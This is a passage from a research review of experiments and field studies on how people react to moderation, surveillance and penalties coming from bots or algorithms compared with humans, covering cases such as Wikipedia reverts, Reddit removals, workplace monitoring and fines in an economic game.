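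Registered newcomers made 2,250 attempts to discuss a revert with one of the major bots, which were not programmed to reply. Some of these 918 users may not have realised they were writing to software, and others may have hoped its owner was reading. They wanted to influence the decision but could not do so by writing to a bot.

### What the message says

*The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia* (Zheng et al., 2019) followed 10,000 people who registered in spring 2018, of whom 610 were still editing at least two months after their first session. Newcomers who received a message from a "protector" bot, the type that polices edits, had lower odds of continuing to edit that long (coefficient −0.433), while those who received a message from a person had higher odds (0.528).

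The human messages included welcomes and ordinary conversation, so this doesn't compare bots' reverts with people's. Someone who keeps editing also has more time to receive human messages. Among the protector bots, ClueBot NG, which contacted 911 of the newcomers, had a coefficient of −0.740, while XLinkBot, which removes links that break the rules, had one of +0.783. XLinkBot's messages were longer and friendlier and gave the specific reason for the revert.

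The results do not establish that politeness solves the problem. In the regression, newcomers who dealt with protector bots as a group were less likely to stay than those greeted by humans, although Stevens Institute of Technology, where the research team worked, announced the opposite. XLinkBot is the exception, but it contacted only 52 people in the sample. About three of them would have stayed at the overall survival rate, and the coefficient implies six or seven. People who add an unsuitable link may also be more committed than people who add an insult.

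Faulkner and colleagues tested wording more directly. In late 2011, they had Huggle randomly send either its standard first warning or a rewritten one, and the person using Huggle didn't know which. The software and the kind of sender stayed the same, so a difference between the groups would come from the wording. Among editors with at least five earlier edits, those who got a shorter warning kept up their editing better over the next three days (p = 0.03), as did those whose warning was both shorter and more personal (p = 0.01). A personal tone alone made no significant difference (p = 0.135).

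The groups had 26 to 44 people each, and the researchers chose the three-day period after seeing that it often gave the largest effect. They also left out anyone who was later blocked, which could hide a harmful response to either message. The experiment is a good model for testing attribution, but its results need repeating on a larger scale. In an earlier experiment with such warnings, *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic*, the message that worked best depended on why the newcomer had joined, according to the summary in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026).

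Some Wikipedia language editions use FlaggedRevs, a system that hides certain edits from the public until a reviewer approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) examined 17 of these editions and found that the system reduced the rate at which newcomers returned by an extremely small amount. Waiting for approval may feel less like rejection than having an edit reverted and receiving a warning.

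Getting a reply from a person seems to make newcomers slightly more likely to edit. On English Wikipedia, every new account now has a volunteer mentor, but about a quarter of newcomers' questions never get a reply. Zhou, Chen and Budak studied 34,073 newcomers who had asked a question, matching those who received a reply with similar people who didn't. Of those who received a reply, 22% edited an article in the following two weeks, compared with an estimated 20% without one. The effect was larger for questions about rules and norms, at 3.4 percentage points. These newcomers had sought help, and most may not have had an edit reverted, so the benefit of a reply could be larger or smaller for someone whose message to ClueBot NG went unanswered.

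## Experiments on people who see someone else's post removed

Survey experiments can vary the enforcer's name at random while keeping the decision the same, which none of the studies of Reddit, Facebook or Wikipedia did. The drawback is that the participants are onlookers, and the researchers mostly measure their opinions.

### John and ModerHate

In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal in April 2020. Each participant read an offensive post from an unnamed social media platform, and then a message announcing its removal. A blurred copy of the post appeared with the message to make clear which post had been removed.

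The researchers varied the post, the moderator and the explanation for the removal. The post contained either profanity or hate speech, which targeted Mexicans in the American version, Brazilians in the Portuguese one and foreigners in the Dutch one. The moderator was either a platform employee called John (Joost in the Netherlands, Pedro in Portugal) or an algorithm called ModerHate. The removal message either said only that the post broke the rules, linked to the platform's guidelines, or named the offence. About 240 people read each of the twelve combinations.

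Participants then used seven-point scales to rate the fairness of the outcome and of the process, the moderator's legitimacy, the transparency of the removal, and their trust in the moderator. On four of the five measures, ratings of John and ModerHate did not differ significantly. When the post was profane and the message gave no reason, the human scored 0.02 points lower than the algorithm on outcome fairness, 0.06 lower on procedural fairness, 0.07 lower on trust and 0.02 higher on legitimacy. The standard errors are about 0.1, so a true difference of much more than a quarter of a point in either direction is unlikely. The content of the post mattered far more, as participants rated the removal of hate speech 0.92 points higher on outcome fairness than the removal of profanity.

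Transparency was the exception. The table gives the average ratings that the researchers' model estimates.

| What the message contained | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

Gonçalves and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since people often describe algorithms as black boxes. They conclude that when people are given a reason, it matters more than who gave it. This doesn't explain why the algorithm did better when no reason was given. The name "ModerHate" might have given away the reason, but then its advantage should have been larger for hate speech than for profanity. The estimated advantage was instead 0.35 points for profanity and 0.17 for hate speech, although the difference between them isn't significant. Participants may instead have assumed that an algorithm was applying a fixed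 rule, whereas John could have had many different motives.

When an algorithm had removed a profane post, linking to the guidelines, as many platforms do, lowered outcome fairness by 0.28 points and trust by 0.26 compared with giving no reason. When a human had removed it, the link hardly changed outcome fairness (−0.28 + 0.29 = 0.01). The researchers suggest that people expect something tailored to the case from an algorithm and are disappointed by a general rulebook.

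Giving a specific reason made the removal seem more transparent but no fairer. In the survey of Reddit users whose posts had just been removed, by contrast, those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. The onlookers had just read the swearing or slur and could see what was wrong with it, whereas the Reddit users often couldn't see what was wrong with their posts, which may explain the difference. A specific reason did shift trust slightly, by 0.24 points, towards the human moderator, John, which put him a little ahead of the automated one, ModerHate.

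The experiment also tested an implication of the machine heuristic, that people will accept a machine's judgement on swear words but want a human to judge hate speech, which depends more on context. Participants showed no such preference. Switching from profanity to hate speech changed the human's ratings relative to the algorithm's by −0.05 points on outcome fairness and 0.04 points on trust, and neither change was significant.

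This counts against the idea that the best enforcer depends on the offence, but the test could have been stronger. In a pretest, people rated the profane post 3.95 for profanity and the hateful post 3.12, so the two were less distinct than their labels suggest. The algorithm was also called ModerHate, which sounds like a tool built to find hate speech. Both posts were plainly offensive, so participants had little reason to wonder whether the algorithm had misread them.

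### Ambiguous and disputed cases

In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) at Cornell University varied how obvious the offence was on a simulated social network for sharing pictures of food. According to Cornell's press release on Newswise, nearly 400 participants believed they were testing a new platform, while preprogrammed bots played the other users. Participants logged in at least twice a day for two days and saw a comment from one bot to another that was either clear harassment or ambiguous.

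Each comment carried a notice. One version read "our automated system has flagged this comment as harassment", according to *Human vs. Machine*, an article by Unitary, a company that sells moderation software. A second version said other users had flagged the comment, and a third did not say who or what had flagged it. Participants could open the harassment policy and say whether they agreed with the decision, and they filled in a questionnaire at the end.

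When the harassment was clear, participants trusted all three sources about equally. When it was ambiguous, they trusted the AI's decision less and rated the system as less accountable, meaning less likely to act in the interest of all users. Unitary instead reports that participants generally trusted the AI less than they trusted other users, and about as much as an unnamed source, and that only accountability ratings depended on whether the harassment was ambiguous. The accountability finding is safer because both accounts agree on it.

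Unitary adds that participants agreed with the decisions about equally often, and considered them about equally fair, whoever made them. They seem to have doubted the AI because they were less sure whose interests it served, rather than because they thought it got more cases wrong.

The human alternative in this experiment was "other users", which suggests several people rather than one moderator. The Cornell participants might have trusted a single named moderator less. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), 42% of people asked to explain their views of different moderators said in some form that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals.

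Pan and colleagues deliberately looked for posts that divide people. They collected 58 Facebook posts that might count as incitement, hate speech or misinformation, asked 56 people whether each should come down, and kept nine, nearly all among the most disputed. Then 93 American Facebook users each judged four decisions, one each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers chose at random whether to say each post had stayed up or come down. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions weren't real.

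The researchers added up five ratings, including trust, impartiality and whether Facebook should keep using the process, into a legitimacy score from 5 to 25. The algorithm scored 0.78 points below the contractor, with a standard error of 0.60, so the difference could easily be chance. But with only 93 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate disadvantage for the algorithm. The expert panel scored 1.81 points above the algorithm. Each step up in a participant's agreement with the decision was associated with a score 1.87 points higher, slightly more than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring processes.

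Participants also compared the four processes directly, and here the choice of question changed the ranking.

| | Contractor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Most impartial | 9% | 51% |
| Least impartial | 46% | 13% |
| Most trustworthy | 14% | 30% |
| Least trustworthy | 35% | 34% |

(The remaining participants chose the expert panel or the jury.)

Participants overwhelmingly considered the algorithm more impartial than a contractor, but they were split over whether to trust it and rated it no more legitimate than the contractor. If the experiment had measured only impartiality, its results would have shown a clear preference for machines.

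### Two beliefs that cancel out

Some people associate AI with accuracy, while others associate it with missing nuance. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, call these the positive and negative machine heuristics. If an AI label triggers both, average trust may not change even though the label affects nearly everyone. For example, if the label raises trust by half a point among people who think of accuracy and lowers it by half a point among an equal number who think of missed nuance, the average effect is zero.

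The same two researchers tested this with 676 people in *When AI moderates online content* (2022). Participants saw a post that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts, and a decision on whether to flag it. The decision came from an AI, a human or both together. On average, participants trusted the AI as much as the human. Those who associated AI with accuracy and objectivity trusted it more, and those who associated AI with poor judgement of nuance trusted it less.

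The experiment randomly assigned the source of the decision, but not participants' beliefs about machines. Someone who already likes AI will probably both trust its decision and say that machines are accurate, so the link between the two doesn't prove that changing people's beliefs would change their trust.

Some participants received no information about how the system classified posts, others saw a list of the words it used, and a third group could suggest words to add. Suggesting words raised trust by increasing users' sense of agency. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, participants who added their own words trusted the AI as much as a human editor.

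That result fits the procedural justice model, but suggesting a word for a list is a low-stakes way to have a say. No participant was trying to get a post back or had a suggestion turned down.

Political views also seem to affect which belief comes to mind. According to Penn State's account of the companion paper, conservatives and people who distrust others were more likely to trust AI moderation. People who suspect human moderators of political bias may prefer a machine. Two communities could therefore react in opposite ways to the same bot, and a study that pooled them might find no reaction.

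### Studies that favour human moderators

A more recent study from the University of Vienna, *Tackling (misleading) incivility online* (Wiesner, 2026), asked 572 Austrian internet users to evaluate descriptions of how a platform might respond to an uncivil comment. The descriptions varied the type of comment (an insult or misinformation), the moderator (human or AI), whether there was an explanation, and the response (deletion, a warning label, a reminder of the guidelines, or counterspeech, meaning a reply that argues with the comment). Participants found moderation by humans more acceptable than moderation by AI. Barr, writing for the university, says that participants trusted humans more, but the paper's abstract reports acceptance, not trust.

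Two features of the design probably favored the human moderators. All the comments were legal, which leaves more room to argue about whether a platform should intervene. Also, only one of the four responses was deletion. A participant might accept software deleting an insult but find it odd for software to debate vaccines with someone, and an average over all four responses would mix those reactions.

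American respondents viewed AI moderation even less favourably. Kreps, George and colleagues surveyed 1,008 people in October 2022 for *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (2023). In one experiment, a control group read a single sentence saying that advances in AI had led to new technologies. Other groups read about AI that would either enhance or replace human judgement in armed drones, driverless cars or social media moderation. Moderation that replaced human judgement fared worst, with support 18.48% lower and trust 18.73% lower than in the control group.

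The drop in support is weaker evidence against AI moderation than it seems, because the control group rated AI in general and nobody rated a human moderator. The better comparison is between AI that replaces moderators and AI that assists them. Support was 8.87% higher for AI that assists, so roughly half of the drop remained even when humans still used their own judgement. Respondents may have partly disliked social media moderation itself.

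The same people had already rated hypothetical uses of AI in another experiment, which varied their purpose, autonomy, accuracy and regulation. In that experiment, people supported AI moderation about as much as driverless cars, with a difference of no more than about 0.01 on a five-point scale. Across all the uses, full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 compared with human control, while mixed human and machine control made no significant difference. Raising the stated accuracy from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39, three times as much as full autonomy reduced it.

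Every description in that experiment stated how accurate the AI was. The descriptions that produced the 18% drop gave no information about accuracy, and respondents who read about AI replacing moderators were less likely than the control group to believe it could do the job as effectively as people. They may have been thinking of moderation mistakes they had seen.

### Why the answers differ

The experiments mostly agree once their questions and cases are set side by side.

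| Study | Comparison | What participants considered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | Algorithm or named employee | Removal of a plainly offensive post | Fairness, legitimacy, trust | No significant difference |
| Ozanne and colleagues | AI, other users or nobody | A comment flagged as harassment | Accountability | AI rated lower only in ambiguous cases |
| Pan and colleagues | Algorithm or paid contractor | Random decisions on disputed posts | Legitimacy | No significant difference |
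| *When AI moderates online content* | AI, human or both | A decision to flag a post or leave it | Trust | No average difference between AI and human |
| Wiesner | AI or human | Possible responses to legal but uncivil comments | Acceptance | Humans preferred |
| Kreps and colleagues | AI moderation or AI in general | No particular decision | Support, trust | AI moderation rated lower |

People tend to treat AI and humans alike when they judge a specific decision, but to be warier of AI when they judge a policy. Someone can think that ModerHate was right to remove a slur and still not want it in charge, because it might misread sarcasm in the next post. In the experiment on disputed posts, the algorithm tied with a human on legitimacy, even though the score included questions about whether Facebook should keep using the algorithm. This seems to break the pattern, but the human was a paid contractor,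 whom nearly half the participants ranked as the least impartial of the four decision-makers, so the algorithm could tie without being popular.

Whether the decision was visibly correct probably matters too. Only the Cornell experiment varied this directly, and its participants doubted AI when the right answer was unclear. This could also explain why stated accuracy affected Americans' support and why there was no effect for the two plainly offensive posts.

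Disagreeing with a decision appears to have a different effect from being unsure about it. In Pan and colleagues' data, whether people agreed with a decision affected their ratings of the algorithm about as much as their ratings of the other processes (the extra effect was 0.06 points per step, with a standard error of 0.26). This could fit the Cornell result if people judge the decision itself when they are certain of the right answer, and otherwise rely on what they believe about whoever made it.

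Whether a case seems clear also depends on who is judging it. *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content*, from Erasmus University Rotterdam, reports that Aviv Barnoy compared how a platform's AI system, its professional moderators and its registered users judged the same real comments, and found that the three applied different thresholds. A removal that a moderator considers routine may look doubtful to an onlooker. On Reddit, an onlooker who arrives after the removal sees only a placeholder and can't judge the post.

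All but one of these papers were published between 2021 and 2023, so the participants' ideas of what software can understand may be outdated. Gonçalves and colleagues warned that attitudes would change as the technology did. The Austrian study, the newest, still found a preference for humans, but it addressed a different question, so it can't show whether attitudes have changed.

### From onlookers to authors

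Few of the sanctioned users in the Reddit survey thought the removal was appropriate. The experiments with obvious offences are therefore a poor guide to how those users feel, even when the offence would look obvious to others.

The effect of agreement gives a rough idea of how much an author's reaction might differ from an onlooker's. In the experiment with John and ModerHate, participants rated their agreement with the offensive post at 3.33 out of 7 on average, and each extra point of agreement lowered their rating of outcome fairness by 0.13 points. Someone who agreed with the post completely, as its author presumably would, should then rate the removal about 0.48 points less fair than the average onlooker did (3.67 × 0.13). The true gap is probably larger, because the author has also lost the post. Predicting an author's reaction to a bot would require knowing whether people who agree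 with a post react differently to the moderator's name, which the model doesn't test.

Gonçalves and colleagues say that effects on sanctioned users could be stronger than those on onlookers, or even opposite to them. People tend to think that harmful material influences others more than themselves (the third-person effect), so onlookers may be more in favor of removing a hateful post than the person who published it. The researchers take some encouragement from the earlier Reddit study, which also found no significant difference between explanations from people and from bots. But that study measured rule-breaking, while theirs measured opinion, and a user who trusts a bot and a moderator equally might still argue only with the moderator. The two null results could therefore have unrelated causes.

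Checks confirmed that participants also knew what type of moderator had removed the post, whereas a sanctioned user may not notice the moderator's name.

Gonçalves and colleagues say they didn't study people whose own posts were removed, partly because they would have had to prompt participants to write hate speech. Studying a milder offence, such as breaking a rule against mentioning the price of a lens, would avoid that problem.

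## Experiments on people watched, judged or fined by an algorithm

Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which an algorithm or a person watches, judges or fines the participants. These experiments use imaginary offices, laboratory tests and games played for money, not content moderation. But most assign the enforcer at random and make the participant the target, while neither the platform data nor the experiments on onlookers do both.

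### Under surveillance

AutoModerator checks posts as soon as they go up, so users who know about it write under a kind of surveillance. Two pairs of researchers have studied whether people mind surveillance by an algorithm more than surveillance by a person, and reached opposite conclusions.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, argued that people dislike being watched because the watcher may think badly of them, and that an algorithm removes this worry. In one of their five experiments, 117 students read about an app that would track them during a standardised test, counting, for example, how often they left the test to browse the internet. An algorithm ran one version and a company analyst ran the other, and the students read that each version boosted performance by 65%. They had to choose which version would track them in the laboratory later that week, and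 79% chose the algorithm. When they described the experience afterwards, 17% of those who believed an algorithm had tracked them mentioned feeling judged, compared with 36% of those who believed a person was involved.

In another experiment, 215 MBA students considered two job offers. Both companies made employees wear a badge that recorded how much they talked and to whom, but one had an algorithm analyse the data and the other had someone in human resources do it. Students preferred the company with the algorithm, and expected to worry less about being judged there and to have more autonomy. But they expected little autonomy at either company, rating it 2.71 out of 7 with the algorithm and 2.29 with the human analyst. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a third company that monitored nobody, people preferred that one.

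*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) starts from a different fear. Because people think software misses context, they may feel limited to behavior it can't misinterpret. The paper quotes a student whose exams were monitored by software: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now."

In a laboratory experiment, 157 students joined a video call and worked in groups to invent themes for a theme park. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored each group. The feed was actually just another account on the call. After three minutes, every group was told it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone thinking up attractions. Students in the AI groups came up with 27% fewer ideas than those in the research assistant groups. When asked for feedback on the study,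 31% of students in the AI groups criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% in the research assistant groups.

The comparison was flawed because the AI account stayed in the room throughout and sent its criticism in writing, whereas the research assistant came in and spoke. Schlund and Zitek removed both differences in a repeat with 117 students. The 60 students monitored by the AI still had 20% fewer ideas than the 57 monitored by the research assistant (p = 0.021). Seven students in the AI group criticised the surveillance, and none in the other group did.

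The table gives a main result from each experiment. The last column shows the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations (d), and a positive figure favours the algorithm. For the last three experiments by Raveendhran and Fast, d is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Study | Participants and task | Measure | Algorithm | Person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
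| Raveendhran and Fast | 117 students choosing a test tracker | Willingness to use it | 5.10 | 3.81 | 0.64 |
| | 215 MBA students comparing jobs | Likelihood of accepting | 3.54 | 2.66 | 0.54 |
| | 1,101 employed adults imagining a smart badge | Acceptance | 3.10 | 2.70 | 0.22 |
| | 1,063 adults imagining a smart badge | Motivation, compared with tracking by a coworker | 4.91 | 4.64 | 0.18 |
| | 1,003 adults imagining an optional smartwatch | Acceptance | 3.81 | 3.30 | 0.27 |
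| Schlund and Zitek | 107 adults recalling surveillance in their own lives | Autonomy | 2.81 | 3.32 | −0.32 |
| | 157 students inventing attractions | Number of ideas | 6.07 | 8.37 | −0.52 |
| | 117 students inventing attractions | Autonomy | 3.91 | 4.61 | −0.70 |
| | 814 adults imagining evaluation in a call centre | Autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | −0.30 |

(All measures except the number of ideas use seven-point scales.)

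The recall experiment is the weakest of these because participants compared two different events from their own lives. The events in which an algorithm watched them may simply have been worse situations to begin with.

It is also unclear whether the students who produced fewer ideas were showing reactance. Schlund and Zitek expected them to hold back to regain control, since the message had told them to produce more. But in the repeat experiment, students who felt less autonomous didn't produce fewer ideas. The researchers suggest the AI may have made people uneasy or broken their concentration. Students who felt less autonomous were more likely to criticise the surveillance, but only seven students criticised it.

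### Why the results might differ

Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people mind an algorithm when it evaluates them but not when it gives them feedback for their own use. They tested this by asking 814 adults to imagine selling products by phone while an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. Participants expected less autonomy under the algorithm when the purpose was evaluation. When the purpose was to help them develop, expected autonomy was slightly higher under the algorithm (3.18 to 3.03), but this difference could be chance. Intentions to quit followed the same pattern, although the difference in the evaluation groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

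An earlier, similar test by Raveendhran and Fast does not fit this explanation, which implies that bots should do badly because a removal notice is an evaluation. In their experiment with 1,101 employed adults, half read that the badge data would serve only their personal development, and half that the company would use it for business and personnel decisions. Participants accepted the algorithm more readily than a human in both cases, by 0.47 points for personal development and 0.32 for company decisions. The difference between those two gaps could easily be chance (p = 0.48).

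However, the wording of this test was confusing. People in the algorithm group read that no humans would view the data, but half of them also read that their company would use the data to make personnel decisions. Some may have imagined software firing people, and others a harmless report. In both versions, the algorithm was described as analysing conversations and sending suggestions, and it never told anyone that they had done badly. The distinction between evaluation and feedback is still plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the call-centre experiment.

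Another possibility is that people like algorithms in the abstract but dislike them in practice. Most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants gave their opinions before receiving any feedback from an algorithm, whereas Schlund and Zitek's students had just received a criticism, which the researchers sent regardless of what the students had done. Some students disputed it, and one complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the call-centre experiment only imagined being evaluated and still expected less autonomy under the algorithm.

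The studies also differed in who the human watcher was. Having someone in human resources listen to your tone of voice all day is much more embarrassing than having a research assistant look at your theme park for a few minutes. Raveendhran and Fast found some support for this. Among people who disliked their imagined workplace, the intention to quit averaged 3.96 out of 7 with an algorithm, 4.29 with an analyst from an outside company and 4.63 with an analyst from their own. The difference between the algorithm and the outside analyst wasn't quite significant (p = 0.09). Most moderators are strangers to the users they deal with, so a bot would spare those users less embarrassment. That could shrink an algorithm's advantage, but it wouldn't produce the disadvantage that Schlund and Zitek found.

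The algorithm's lead over humans was largest where participants compared the two directly, at 1.29 points for the test tracker and 0.88 for the job offers. It was 0.40 in the badge experiment and 0.51 in the smartwatch experiment, where each participant read about only one. Reddit users whose posts disappear are in the same position as the participants who read about only one, because they don't get to choose between AutoModerator and a volunteer.

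People who work under algorithms also seem to worry about the loss of context. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers compliance* (van der Heijden, 2025) reports on a three-round survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small jobs through online platforms. Those who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust and fairness, which the paper attributes partly to the loss of context. The survey measured real working conditions but didn't assign them at random, so workers who already distrusted a platform may have noticed its surveillance more.

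### Bad news from an AI or a manager

In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) studied how people react to the decision itself. In their first experiment, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project. The company passed the case to either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI trained on ten years of personnel data. The student either got the credit and a job offer or got neither, and rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was.

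Students who won rated the AI and the manager about equally. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points higher than the manager on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.22). Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points but the AI's by only 0.89.

The other experiments mostly repeated this pattern, with some variation in how large the advantage was and when it appeared.

| Participants | Unfavourable decision | AI's fairness compared with a person's |
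|---|---|---|
| 177 students | No credit and no job offer | 0.72 higher |
| 421 American adults | No bonus | 0.53 higher |
| 248 American adults | Dismissal after a car accident | Higher, which went with more acceptance |
| 638 adults, mostly European and African | Dismissal after a car accident | Higher, which went with more acceptance |
| 218 students | Five extra rounds of practice | Higher |
| 1,092 adults, mostly European and African | No bonus | About 0.29 higher |

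In the accident experiments, participants imagined that they had caused an accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and that the company let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The AI had a clear advantage only when participants were dismissed. After a suspension, the AI did not gain acceptance by seeming fairer. Bots may therefore have no advantage in ordinary removals, since losing a post about a lens is much milder than a three-month suspension. But the AI's advantage may instead depend on whether people think they deserved the decision. Many participants may have considered a suspension fair or even generous after causing an accident, while the students who had to do extra practice suffered very little and still rated the AI as fairer.

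The last experiment, which gave a smaller estimate, was the most careful because the manager and the AI relied on the same company manuals. In the earlier experiments, the manager had ten years of experience and the AI had ten years of data, so some participants may have preferred the data.

A third group in that experiment also read that AI can learn human biases from the decisions used to train it. Choi and Chao conclude that this reminder removed the AI's advantage, but their figures don't establish that. With the coding they describe, each coefficient measures a group's distance from the average of all three groups, not from the manager group. The AI group was 0.14 above that average and the reminder group was 0.01 above it, so the manager group was 0.15 below it. The AI's lead over the manager was therefore about 0.29 points without the reminder and 0.16 with it. The paper gives the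 same coefficient and p-value (0.01, p = 0.86) for comparing the reminder group with the manager group and with the ordinary AI group, which makes sense only if neither is a direct comparison. The reminder may have halved the AI's advantage or had no effect.

Choi and Chao theorize that when a decision goes against people, they look more closely at who made it, and that they regard an AI as fairer because it has no emotions. Earlier research found a different pattern among applicants, who reacted better to a human than to an algorithm when they were accepted and about equally to both when they were rejected. Choi and Chao suggest that this is because the applicants hoped to gain something new, while the employees in their own experiments stood to lose something they had. If so, regulars on Reddit should prefer to hear bad news from a bot, while newcomers trying to join a community shouldn't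 care much. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and none of their experiments tested it.

### Clicking dots and inventing rides

The students who had to do extra practice did a real task, clicking on as many dots as they could in a fixed time. An AI or a research assistant then supposedly assessed their performance. However well they had done, they all had to do five more rounds of practice before a final round that counted.

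Choi and Chao's experiment closely resembles Schlund and Zitek's theme-park experiments. In both studies, a research assistant or a supposed AI criticized students regardless of their performance. But Choi and Chao's students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, while Schlund and Zitek's students complained more about the AI.

One likely reason is that the tasks differed. Software can count clicks accurately, and a research assistant would add little and might make mistakes or show favouritism. Judging whether a group has enough good ideas for a theme park is harder, partly because a group that has gone quiet may be thinking. This explanation fits the machine heuristic, but it rests on comparing results from two laboratories that also differed in other ways. Gonçalves and colleagues found no such pattern in moderation when they varied the offence in a single experiment, although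 their participants were onlookers.

The dots experiment is weaker evidence about behaviour. Choi and Chao conclude that the AI improved performance indirectly, because it seemed fairer and students who saw the decision-maker as fairer scored higher in the final round. But the students rated fairness after that round, so doing well may have led them to give higher ratings to whoever had made them practise. An indirect effect also doesn't show that students judged by the AI scored higher overall.

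In the same experiment, participants rated how objective and how unemotional the decision-maker was. Only the perceived lack of emotion helped to explain both the AI's higher fairness ratings and the better scores. Users who suspect that a moderator dislikes them may care more about a bot's lack of feelings than about its accuracy.

### A fine from a computer or a person

Participants in experiments so far have mostly faced imaginary penalties. In *Judged by Robots*, however, Locci and Massoni (2025) fined rule-breakers real money. They used a public-goods game, in which people gain by keeping money for themselves but the group does best if everyone contributes.

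Each group had four contributors and an external observer. In every round, each contributor received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. The project paid every contributor half of the total put in, so a contributor's income before any fine was

income = 200 − c + 0.5 × C,

where c is what that person contributed and C is what all four contributed together. If everyone gave 200, each earned 400 points. If one person gave only 100 and the others gave everything, that person earned 100 + 0.5 × 700 = 450, and the others earned 350 each.

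Anyone who gave less than 200 had to pay a fine, and could choose whether the computer or the external observer would impose it. The game had three versions:

- With a fixed penalty, a table set the fine for each contribution, and the computer and the observer both had to follow it. Giving 100 points might cost 95, which would leave the rule-breaker in the example with 355, less than the 400 for obeying.
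- With two possible penalties, the same contribution could cost 95 or 150 points. The computer picked one at random with equal chances, while the observer chose between them.
- With an unknown penalty, participants knew only that the computer or the observer would subtract some points.

The game lasted 20 rounds, with new groups each round. The researchers paid participants for one round at 3.7 cents a point, so a fine of 95 points could cost about €3.50.

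Rule-breakers preferred the computer when the penalty was uncertain and they had broken the rule by a lot. Self-interest could explain this without any belief that computers are fairer. In the version with two penalties, someone who gave 100 points could expect to lose 122.5 to the computer on average. If p is the chance that the observer picks the harsher penalty, the expected loss to the observer is

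95 + 55p,

which is more than 122.5 whenever p is above one half. People who had kept most of their points had good reason to expect an angry observer, and the computer at least gave them an even chance. Someone who had held back only a little might hope for mercy from a person. On Reddit, spammers might then prefer bots while people who had made small mistakes would rather deal with a moderator.

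However, participants rated the fairness of each fine after receiving it, and their ratings were mostly similar for the computer and the observer. The exception was a mild fine in the version with two penalties. Participants considered it fairer when the observer had chosen it than when the computer had landed on it (p = 0.0002), although they lost the same number of points.

People seem to give a human enforcer credit for being lenient, but only if they can see that a harsher option was available. Participants gave the observer no extra credit for a mild fine when the table fixed the amount or when they didn't know the possible penalties. As in Blount's ultimatum games, people cared whether somebody had chosen the result, but here the choice worked in the human's favour.

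A moderator who silently removes a post when a ban was possible probably gets no credit for leniency. The moderator can make the leniency visible by writing "this would normally be a ban, but I've only removed the post". A bot could send the same message, but users would have less reason to believe that anyone had spared them.

Participants rated a severe fine as less fair when the observer had chosen it than when the observer had to follow the table (p = 0.017). They didn't rate the chosen fine as significantly less fair than a severe fine from the computer (p = 0.15), so in this game a lenient choice raised fairness ratings more clearly than a harsh choice lowered them.

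The participants chose their own punisher, which complicates the comparison. Those who chose the observer may have hoped for leniency and been especially pleased to get it, whereas those who chose the computer had deliberately given up that chance.

The observers could also hand the decision to an algorithm. They were generally reluctant to do so, but less so when they had no discretion over the penalty. Moderators might likewise be more willing to let AutoModerator enforce the ban on prices than to let it decide which jokes go too far, because they value the part of the work that requires judgement.

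Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, found a similar mismatch between which decision-maker people wanted and how they rated its decisions. Over 60% of participants affected by decisions about how to redistribute money wanted an algorithm to make them, but participants rated the decisions made by humans more favourably. A survey asking Reddit users whether they want bots or people to enforce the rules could therefore mislead a platform about how users will react to an actual removal.

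### Less blame, and less consideration

People may be less angry at a bot because they think it couldn't have acted differently. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) tested this in six experiments in China. The participants were onlookers, but the experiments measured their wish to punish the decision-maker, which most of the moderation studies don't.

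In the first experiment, 172 people read about a married couple with equal assets and incomes who applied to the same bank for credit cards. Either a bank employee or an algorithm gave the husband a limit of 50,000 yuan and the wife 30,000. The desire to punish the decision-maker averaged 5.29 out of 7 for the employee and 4.97 for the algorithm. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.073), but it was in the same direction in the later experiments on discrimination by education, ethnicity, age and sex.

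Participants thought that algorithms had less free will than people, which helped to explain why they wanted to punish algorithms less. The researchers also changed how much free will participants attributed to the decision-maker, which gives better evidence than a correlation. The gap narrowed when the algorithm seemed more human or the participant tended to see human qualities in machines. A moderation bot with a cheerful name and a personality might therefore attract more blame than one without them.

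Even so, people wanted to punish the algorithm almost as much as the employee. The algorithm's average score was close to 5 out of 7, which suggests that people do blame software. Some participants may have scored it lower because they saw no point in punishing an algorithm, or because they blamed the people who built it. On Reddit, those people would be the subreddit's moderators.

A bot may get less consideration as well as less blame. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies comparing how people treat artificial and human partners who perform equally well. Their meta-analysis combined 468 results from 146 of them.

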